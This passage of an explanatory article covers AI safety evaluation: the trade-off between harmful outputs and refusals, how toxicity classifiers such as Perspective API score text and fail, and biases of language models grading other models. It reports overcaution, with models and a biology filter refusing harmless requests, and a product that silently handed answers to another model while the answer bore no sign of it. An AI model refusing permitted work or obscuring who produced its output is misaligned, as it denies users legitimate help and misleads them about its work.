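Still, the instructions could produce such posts only because the model had learned to write them and its safety training was too weak to prevent them. A more robust model might have ignored the instructions or answered the extremist posts without imitating them.

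In an older case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting hate speech on Twitter less than 24 hours after its release in 2016. The Allen Institute for AI's *Real Toxicity Prompts*, a summary of the 2020 study, cites Tay as a warning about training on web text.

### Refusing harmless requests

A developer can reduce harmful output by making a model more cautious, but the model may then refuse requests that only resemble harmful ones. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version of GPT-4 replied that it couldn't help people obtain "illegal or harmful products". The later version warned about smoking and then suggested places to look.

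Anthropic's table shows the same trade-off. For all four models with both results, the app's system prompt reduced harmful responses and increased refusals of harmless requests. Sonnet 5's harmful responses fell from 3.33% to 0.80%, while its unnecessary refusals rose from 0.59% to 1.54%. Harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones in ordinary use, so even a small increase in unnecessary refusals can affect many people.

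A separate filter that checks requests before the model answers can block many more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Claude Fable 5 launched with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic expected many false alarms but judged that misuse of the model in biology could do more damage.

Outside testers found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks with checkable results, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The system classified science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. It recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so someone who read only the answer could have thought Fable 5 wrote it.

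In Anthropic's own test, Fable 5 refused 0.59% of harmless requests in the app. This is compatible with the outside testers' figure because they used the complete product, while Anthropic tested the model without its production filters and on different questions. A biologist therefore can't use a low refusal rate in a system card to predict how often the product will block an ordinary question.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the number of biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026. The company continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can help both medical researchers and people planning an attack.

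## How toxicity is scored

A model's reported toxicity rate depends partly on the classifier that scored its output. Most published rates come from Perspective API, which will close at the end of 2026. Evaluators therefore need a replacement, but the candidates share several of Perspective API's weaknesses.

### From raters to a score

Google's subsidiary Jigsaw trained Perspective on millions of comments from sources such as Wikipedia and *The New York Times*. According to Jigsaw's documentation, as reproduced by the software maker ModsysML, three to ten crowdsourced raters read each comment and marked whether it was toxic. The comment's label is the share of raters who marked it toxic, so six out of ten gives a label of 0.6. Perspective learns to predict this share from the text. For languages with few labelled comments, Jigsaw machine-translated labelled English ones.

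A score of 0.7 is meant to predict that seven in ten readers would call the text toxic, not to measure how bad the text is. A mild insult that everyone recognizes can therefore score higher than a veiled threat that readers disagree about.

With only three raters, a label is a rough estimate. If 70% of all readers would find a comment toxic, three random raters will produce a label of 0.33 or lower about 22% of the time. The label also depends on who the raters are. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic.

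Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, argue that the score doesn't reliably correspond to agreement among raters either. One reason is that Jigsaw normalized scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic, which is far more than in most real collections. Suppose a score of 0.7 did mean a 70% chance of being toxic in that set. In a collection where 5% of texts are toxic, the odds for a text with the same score would be

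(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.12

which is a probability of only about 11%.

They also point out that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, GPT-3.5's continuations were slightly longer than this on average, so Perspective may not have scored the end of many of them.

### Choosing a threshold

To turn scores into a toxicity rate, an evaluator picks a threshold and counts the texts that reach it. Here are made-up scores for ten answers from each of two models:

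- Model A: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.55, 0.58, 0.62, 0.65, 0.68
- Model B: 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95

| Threshold | Model A's toxicity rate | Model B's toxicity rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 10% |

A single toxicity rate can't show how the two models differ. Model A often writes text that only some readers would find toxic, while Model B occasionally writes text that nearly everyone would. The same answers therefore make Model A look worse than Model B at a threshold of 0.5 and better at 0.7.

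Jigsaw's documentation recommends that social scientists try thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9, and that developers filtering training data use 0.9 or 0.95, because lower thresholds increase the potential for bias. RealToxicityPrompts and many later tests of language models use 0.5, which is below all of these. Hartmann and colleagues add that researchers often don't report which threshold they used.

### Silent changes to Perspective

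Even with a fixed threshold, toxicity rates from different years may not be comparable, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, using the same texts that were scored in 2020.

| | Original scores | Scores in 2023 |
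|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

(The paper puts the fall in toxic prompts at 49%, but these counts give 46%.)

Many of the prompts that were no longer scored as toxic contained words such as "black", "white" or "sex", while the largest score increases were mostly for prompts with slurs. The new version may well have been more accurate, but a model scored in 2023 would look less toxic than one scored in 2020 even if both had written the same text.

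The changes also affected rankings. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University, had added models at different times and kept each one's original scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of them, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th least toxic to 23rd, though its share of toxic outputs fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many of the models were therefore too close together for their ranks to mean much.

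A more serious problem arises when researchers compare a new method with old published figures. UDDIA, a technique for making models less toxic, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% when its developers published it, but the same outputs scored 23.6% a few months later. The developers had taken their figures for rival methods from a 2021 paper. After Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything together, UDDIA compared less well with its rivals on this measure.

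They recommend that researchers use the same version to rescore all the texts in a comparison, which will soon be impossible with Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the last day of service is 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

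### What evaluators can use instead

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. To preserve a record, they have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive lets researchers check old results and compare new classifiers with Perspective, but it can't score a new model's output. For that, evaluators have several options:

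- Detoxify is an open classifier trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts content into 13 categories. OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name, so it could cause the same problem as Perspective's silent updates.
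- Llama Guard, from Meta, and ShieldGemma, from Google, are language models that judge a text against a written policy. Evaluators can keep a fixed copy of the model, but the results also depend on the policy, and researchers rarely keep careful track of its versions.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both fixed versions and a clear statement of what it measures. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or open-weight classifiers whose scores have been checked against real frequencies.

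Toxicity scores can depend heavily on the classifier. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) compared seven systems, including Perspective and GPT-4o, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people, and found that they scored identical sentences very differently. One source of disagreement was sentences that used a slur for a group while praising its members, for example as "great people". According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent Detecting Hate Speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated such sentences as harmful, while other systems gave more weight to the positive message.

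### Words that mislead classifiers

Toxicity classifiers often react to particular words rather than how they are used. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces such errors to the training data, where most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were labeled toxic, so the classifier learned to associate those mentions with toxicity.

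Commercial services still had this problem in a more recent audit. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five services, including Perspective and OpenAI's. These often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged replies that argued against hate, and slurs that members of a group used about themselves. They also missed implicit hate, such as a statement that ties a person's worth to the melanin in their skin without using a slur or naming a group. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

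An experiment on the streaming site Twitch provides more direct evidence that the words themselves are responsible. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) describes how researchers sent more than 107,000 comments through AutoMod, the site's chat filter. On some datasets, AutoMod let through up to 94% of hateful messages, but it removed all of these messages when the researchers added slurs to them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people.

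#### Dialects and languages

Dialect can also raise a score. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that the classifier toxic-bert gave African-American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of standard American English. Ghimire argues that the threshold does more harm than the score, because it turns a difference in scores into a difference in treatment. For example, if a remark scored 0.40 in standard English and 0.72 in African-American English, a site with a threshold of 0.7 would remove only the second version.

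*Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of the safety filters in image generators, found that unusual spelling didn't explain the bias against dialect. It compared text in dialect with text containing a similar amount of typing errors. The bias varied widely. One text filter's error rate on harmless prompts was 28 percentage points higher for Chicano English than for standard English, while the gaps for Indian English were close to zero.

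Newer systems haven't solved the problem in other languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in 11 languages, from a simple word list to two current multilingual guard models (language models built to detect unsafe text). The test cases included harmful messages and harmless ones that resembled them. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was less accurate than an individual native speaker at telling the two apart. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages, but results for Arabic and for Hindi in Latin script stayed near chance.

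Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that sells safety technology. The researchers propose that systems detect harmful behaviour, such as a demand for secrecy, instead of harmful vocabulary. Their results show a problem with existing systems, but they haven't tested whether this approach would fix it.

Because of these errors, a language model that writes about gay people without hostility may get a worse toxicity score than it deserves, and one that expresses prejudice politely may get a better one. If developers filter training data with the same classifier that later grades the model, the evaluation can also miss the filter's mistakes. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues warn that such a filter removes a disproportionate amount of African-American English, which leaves the model worse at understanding it, and a toxicity score doesn't measure that loss.

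### Toxic text and unsafe text

A perfect toxicity classifier would still miss many dangerous answers, because toxicity is about how readers react to a text, while safety is about the harm it could do. Swearing in praise of a friend's idea is rude but harmless. "Don't tell your mum about our chats", an example from Sabadin and colleagues, contains no rude words. It is innocent if an older brother is planning a surprise present but could be part of grooming if the sender is an adult stranger, and no classifier can distinguish these cases using only the message.

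Jain and colleagues scored English prompts and model outputs with both Perspective, a toxicity detector, and Llama Guard, a safety detector. The correlation between the scores was 0.78, so one score accounts for about 61% (0.78²) of the variation in the other.

The researchers then examined the texts on which the two disagreed most. Perspective was better at detecting open abuse, hate speech and insults, while Llama Guard caught subtler unsafe outputs and kinds of danger that Perspective doesn't cover. The test used web passages chosen to include plenty of toxic language, so the correlation would probably be lower for requests for dangerous instructions. An evaluator interested in both abuse and dangerous advice therefore needs to measure them separately.

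### Language models as toxicity raters

A general-purpose language model can also rate toxicity if given the same instructions as human raters. *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models this way in 28 languages, using about 1,100 toxic prompts per language. Most prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, and professional translators adapted them to the local culture. Most languages also had 50 to 100 added prompts that could offend native speakers without any profanity. One Thai example is a question about the role of a monarch, a sensitive subject in Thailand.

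Three people scored each text's overall toxicity from 1 to 5 and seven specific harms, such as insults and violence, from 1 to 3. Agreement between human raters averaged 0.62 on a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

GPT-4 Turbo came closest to this figure, at 0.22 below it. Google's Gemma 7B was 0.41 below, and the smaller Gemma 2B was 0.54 below, so it agreed with people only slightly more than by chance. The comparison probably favours the models, because the researchers compared people with one another but each model with the human majority, which is usually more consistent than a single rater.

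Results looked much better by simple accuracy than by kappa. Llama Guard matched the human label more often than the other nine models, but its kappa was second to last. It almost never flagged harmless texts, which suggests that it usually answered "no harm". Gemma 2B flagged up to 40% of harmless texts.

The models recognized violence, sexual content and insults fairly well. They did much worse on bias, attacks on identity and especially microaggressions, which are subtle slights such as asking someone "where are you really from?" They often skipped the middle of the three-point scale and rated a text as either harmless or extreme, so they missed harm that depended on context.

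A list of toxic words in each language caught only 24.3% of the toxic prompts on average, so most of the test required more than spotting known words. In languages with less text online, every model agreed less with people, by up to about 10%.

The team collected these ratings in May 2024, and newer models may do better. The human raters also disagreed with each other, with agreement of 0.62, so part of a model's disagreement with the majority may reflect real differences of opinion about what is offensive.

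## How a model grades other outputs, and its biases

Model judges rate many qualities besides toxicity, such as how helpful, clear or accurate an answer is. Developers use these ratings to rank models on leaderboards and to pick the preferred answers for preference training. A judge that is biased towards a certain kind of answer can distort both the rankings and the training.

### Three ways to grade

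The practice became popular with Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They described three procedures:

- In single-answer grading, the judge reads a question and one answer and gives a score out of 10.
- In pairwise comparison, it reads a question and two answers and either picks the better one or declares a tie.
- In reference-guided grading, it also receives a solution to check the answers against.

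Scoring answers one at a time takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair. With 20 models, it takes 20 judgments per question instead of 190. But scores are coarse, so two answers that both get an 8 may still differ in quality, and the whole scale can shift if the developer switches judges.

A reference answer helps most when a question has a correct answer. In a small test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders, for 20 judgments in all. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, it made this mistake 6 times, often because it copied an error from the answer it was grading. When it solved the problem separately and then received its own solution as the reference, it made the mistake only 3 times.

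### Agreement with people on MT-Bench

MT-Bench, from the same paper, is a benchmark of 80 two-part questions in eight categories. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs, casting about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

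The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person on the first part of each question, and how often two people agreed with each other.

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

The 85% that people usually quote covers only the votes on which both GPT-4 and the person had a firm preference, about two thirds of the total.

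GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other, but this doesn't require better judgment than theirs. Suppose that on each question, nine in ten raters prefer the same answer. Two random raters will then agree 82% of the time, while a judge that always picks the majority's answer will agree with a random rater 90% of the time.

Agreement also rose with the gap between the models, from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a base model that often failed to answer properly, so many of the comparisons were easy. A developer comparing two versions of the same model is likely to see agreement nearer 70%.

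### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and favoured the first answer in 30%. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent in only 24% and favoured the first answer in 75%. Claude's preference became much weaker when the researchers renamed the assistants, so part of it was for the label "Assistant A".

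That was a hard test, since even people couldn't always tell the answers apart. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) confirmed with 15 judges that verdicts depend more on order when the answers are close in quality. The length of the answers had little effect on how much order mattered. The direction of the bias changed with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench but tended to favour the second answer on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. A developer therefore can't measure the bias on one task and apply the same correction to all others.

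Researchers use two measures that are easy to confuse. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. The other measure, usually just called position bias, is

position bias = |share of judgments won by the first answer − 0.5|

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders and never declares a tie. On 80 pairs it picks the same answer twice, on 15 it picks whichever comes first, and on 5 it picks whichever comes second. The flip rate is 20%. The answer shown first wins 80 + 30 = 110 of the 200 judgments, or 55%, so the position bias is 0.05. If the 20 flips had split evenly, the position bias would be zero, although the verdict would still have depended on the order in a fifth of the pairs.

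#### Twenty-one judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured these biases in 21 judges from nine providers. They collected about 541,000 judgments on the benchmarks MT-Bench, JudgeBench (where one answer is objectively correct) and RewardBench (where each pair has a preferred and a rejected answer). All judges ran at temperature 0 with a single prompt and grading rubric. They switched reasoning off in most of the models that had it and limited it to 128 tokens in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results don't show how these models judge when they can reason at length.

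The table gives results on MT-Bench for seven of the judges. Test–retest reliability measures how consistently a judge gives the same verdicts when it repeats its judgments, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The last column is the correlation between the verdict and the difference in the answers' lengths.

| Judge | Position bias | Flip rate | Test–retest reliability | Length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
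| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.992 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.988 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.932 | 0.0018 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.888 | 0.0004 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 0.095 | 0.917 | 0.0044 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.958 | 0.0032 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | – | – | 0.0025 |

Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model. It could differ widely between models from the same company, such as the two Gemini 2.5 models.

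A judge with low position bias can still be unreliable. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of 0.020 but changed its verdict on 18% of pairs, almost as often as Qwen 3 8B. Its bias score was low because the changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Norman and colleagues recommend checking position bias before using a judge, but MiniMax M2.7 would pass that check, so developers should also check how often the verdict changes.

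(The reported figures don't quite fit the formula. Without ties, position bias can be at most half the flip rate, yet for Qwen 3 8B the two are nearly equal. The judges could declare ties, which lower the first answer's share of wins, so ties may have affected the scores.)

### Inconsistency between runs

A judge can also change its verdict when the prompt stays the same. Shi and colleagues measure this with repetition stability, the share of repeated runs on a question that give the most common verdict, averaged over questions. If a judge answers A, A and B, its stability on that question is 2/3. Most of their judges scored above 0.85 even at temperature 1, and GPT-4 scored 0.97.

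Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make a judge fully repeatable. At that setting, the judges in the larger study had an average test–retest reliability of 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench, both below 1.

Repeatability is also not evidence of fairness. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge and had the worst position bias. Both can be true because a judge that always picks the first answer would repeat the same verdicts on every run. Since Qwen's verdicts hardly varied between identical prompts, its flips must have come almost entirely from swapping the order of the answers. MiniMax M2.7 was less repeatable, so some of its flips were probably random.

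### Preference for length

Judges may prefer a longer answer even when the extra text adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase the items, then placed the rephrased list before the original, so that a five-item list became ten items. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

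In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of test into a general method. They change an answer in a way that shouldn't affect its quality, such as by lengthening it or adding an invented citation, and record how often the model's verdict stays the same.

The bias is much harder to detect in ordinary answers, because longer ones are often better. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which describes a tool for analysing evaluations, found that models with longer answers won more often on MT-Bench, both when GPT-4 judged and when the human raters did. A correlation between length and winning can therefore reflect good judgment.

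This makes the length results of Norman and colleagues puzzling. They found a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges and concluded that length preference has become a much smaller problem. But if people tend to prefer the longer answers on MT-Bench, even an unbiased judge that agrees with people should show a clear positive correlation. The judges are unlikely to all penalize length by just enough to cancel this out. The calculation may have hidden the effect, for example by reversing the verdicts for swapped answers but not the length differences.

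A controlled test of some of the same models gave different results. Soumik (2026), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, took 50 answers and had a model expand each one to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. The score is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one, so 0 means no preference.

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | Length correlation on MT-Bench |
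|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Three of the five judges clearly preferred padded answers. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and each of the five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. The judges can therefore recognize useful detail, but some also reward text that has none. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the padding, and other kinds of filler might be less appealing. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also reports that three of four judges showed a length preference and the fourth showed none.

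Formatting had an even larger effect. When the five judges compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text), four strongly preferred the markdown, with scores between +0.40 and +0.76. GPT-4o scored +0.10. On 30 of these pairs, those four judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Two annotators are too few for a precise comparison, but a model that formats its answers heavily may do better with these judges than it would with people.

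### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's win rate was 10 points higher when it judged itself than when people judged it, and Claude-v1's was 25 points higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, so Zheng and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models were showing self-preference.

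Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026), in *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had four models compare dictionary definitions without knowing their source, and found a raw self-preference of up to 73.3 percentage points. But a strong model should often prefer its own answer, because its answer is often better. To measure bias, researchers need to know what a fair judge would have chosen.

#### Comparing answers of equal quality

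Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove quality from the comparison. Their method has four steps:

1. Twenty models answer the same 100 questions.
2. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score every answer from 0 to 10. If the average scores of two answers to a question differ by no more than 0.25, the pair counts as equal in quality.
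3. Each of the 20 models judges equal pairs that include its own answer, in both orders. The researchers record how often it picks its own answer both times.
4. The model also judges equal pairs written by two other models. One answer in each pair is the target, and the researchers record how often the model picks the target both times.

The self-preference score is the first rate minus the second:

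self-preference = own answer chosen in both orders − target chosen in both orders

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three had no significant bias. Better models weren't consistently less biased. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, so its score is 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% and the target in 42.2%, so its score is −0.229, which means it was biased against its own answers.

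The second rate is needed because judges differ in how often they keep the same choice after the swap. Nothing about the target makes it special, so a judge should pick it in about half the pairs where its choice stays the same. LongCat picked the target in 43.4% of pairs, which implies that it kept its choice in about 87% of them. A fair judge that kept its choice equally often would pick its own answer about 43% of the time.

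The subtraction can't fully remove a judge's general preference for a style or length, although Yang and colleagues say it also does this. Suppose a judge favours bullet points and uses more of them than other models. It will often choose its own answers because of their bullet points, while the targets will have no more bullet points than the answers beside them. The self-preference score would therefore include this effect, even though the judge would favour anyone else's bullet points just as much.

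The pairs may also be less equal in quality than their scores suggest. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the 0.25 threshold. Three experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of similar quality, and their grouping matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs, though these cases were chosen to be hard. Because the scores are noisy, the better model's answer will sometimes be better even in an "equal" pair. This can't explain Claude's result, since Claude wrote high-quality answers and still marked its own answers down.

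A self-preference score near zero can also mean that a model is a poor judge. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.001, but when one answer was better by at least 2.5 points, it picked the better one only 51% of the time. Thirteen of the 20 models were right at least 80% of the time on that test, and only three of those had a self-preference score within 0.08 of zero.

#### Other ways to separate the two

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) takes questions the judge got wrong and tests whether it votes for its own wrong answer more often than for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. If the difficulty of the question were the only cause, the judge should vote for each wrong answer about equally often.

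In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges grade selections instead of written text, which removes most stylistic clues to authorship. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and they slightly favoured others' selections. Among selections of equal quality, judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true. This suggests that much of the apparent self-preference in written text could come from style, and that an evaluator should at least hide authorship labels.

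*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models from their own family, which may share their training data and writing style. Hiding the models' names doesn't solve this problem. A developer who avoids using a model to grade itself could still see the bias when using another model from the same company.

### Whether 85% agreement means a kappa of 0.48

Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48. For all 21 judges, kappa was 34 to 41 points below percent agreement, which they attribute to chance agreement.

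Chance agreement can't explain a gap that large. With two equally common labels, two raters would agree by chance half the time, so 85% agreement gives

κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

If three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be a third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. For 85% agreement to give a kappa of 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 71%, which would require one label to be far more common than the others. But the researchers describe the labels on MT-Bench as balanced.

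The likely explanation is that the two figures cover different sets of answers. The agreement percentage leaves out every pair that people called a tie. The definition of kappa has no such exclusion, and the paper treats MT-Bench as having three labels (A, B and tie) with chance agreement of about a third. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had 85.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.484. If chance agreement is a third, that kappa implies an observed agreement of

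0.333 + 0.484 × 0.667 ≈ 0.656

or about 66%, which is also how often GPT-4 agreed with people in 2023 when ties counted.

Sonnet's gap of 36.7 points therefore has two parts. Including ties lowers agreement by 19.5 points, from 85.1% to about 65.6%, and correcting for chance lowers it by another 17.2, to a kappa of 0.484. The split depends on how often people and the judge declare ties. If people declared ties on 18% of pairs and the judge never did, kappa would again be about 0.49, but chance correction would account for 21 of the 36 points. In either case, chance correction explains roughly half of the gap.

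Results without this mismatch support the explanation. RewardBench has only two labels and no human ties. Mixtral 8x22B, an older open-weight model, had 85.2% agreement on it and a kappa of 0.679, close to the 0.70 that the formula predicts. Soumik counted ties in both agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, where the best judge had 71.0% and 0.549, a gap of only 16 points.

The judges' kappa of 0.48 also means that they agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Two people agreed 63% of the time on MT-Bench with ties included, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.45 if chance agreement is a third. The advice to report kappa is still good, provided that kappa and the percentage agreement are calculated on the same pairs.

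### Remedies and how well they work

Evaluators usually correct for position bias by asking the judge twice, with the answers in both orders, and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times. They can also give the judge a rubric (a list of criteria to score) or tell it to reason step by step before its verdict. Soumik compared these methods on 400 MT-Bench pairs. The rubric had five criteria, including accuracy and completeness. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label, with ties included.

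| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |

Asking in both orders helped every judge a little, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant. The rubric alone changed scores by −1.0 to +2.2 points, and none of these changes were significant. Combining all three methods raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, while the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed. The cheaper Flash ended up with the highest score in the table.

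#### When swapping lowers the score

Every judge was less accurate on LLMBar when asked to compare each pair of answers in both orders. In this benchmark, one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 83.5% to 76.0%.

The scoring explains much of this. Suppose a judge changes its verdict on 15% of pairs when the order of the two outputs is swapped. If it sees only one order, it will get about half of those pairs right by luck. If it sees both, those pairs all become ties, which count as wrong because LLMBar has no ties. The judge's score falls by 7.5 points even though its judgment is no worse. In practice, an evaluator could treat these ties as a warning and send them to a person.

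Step-by-step reasoning did better on LLMBar. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 74.0% to 87.0% and lowered no judge's score. Using the rubric alone was risky, since it lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 66.5% to 58.5%.

#### Rubrics and self-preference

Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by having judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding the winner. A familiar style should have less influence when the judge has to decide which answer is more accurate. In four models with a strong bias towards themselves, self-preference fell by an average of 31.5%, and the models could still recognize clearly better answers.

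Most of the 31.5% reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. If the 31.5% is a simple average, the other three models improved by only about 19% on average. Asking for step-by-step reasoning instead sometimes made self-preference slightly worse, so a method that improves agreement with people can leave this bias in place.

#### Repeated runs

Repeating the same prompt and taking the majority verdict removes random variation, but verdicts vary little at temperature 0. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, a single run matched the majority verdict on 96.9% of MT-Bench pairs and 95.0% of JudgeBench pairs. Voting could help more at higher temperatures, where verdicts vary more.

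Voting over repeated judgments also can't remove a bias that appears in every run, such as Qwen 3 8B's tendency to favor the answer in one position. An evaluator who can make only two judgments per pair will usually learn more by swapping the order of the answers than by repeating the same prompt.

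## When a model's grades can be trusted

MT-Bench scores a judge model on whether it picks the answer people prefer. This suits a travel blog post, but it's a poor test for a physics problem, where many readers can't tell which of two confident solutions is correct and may choose the longer or better-written one. A judge can match human preferences and still approve wrong answers, so evaluators need separate evidence that it matches preferences and that it recognizes correct answers.

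### Labels that don't depend on taste

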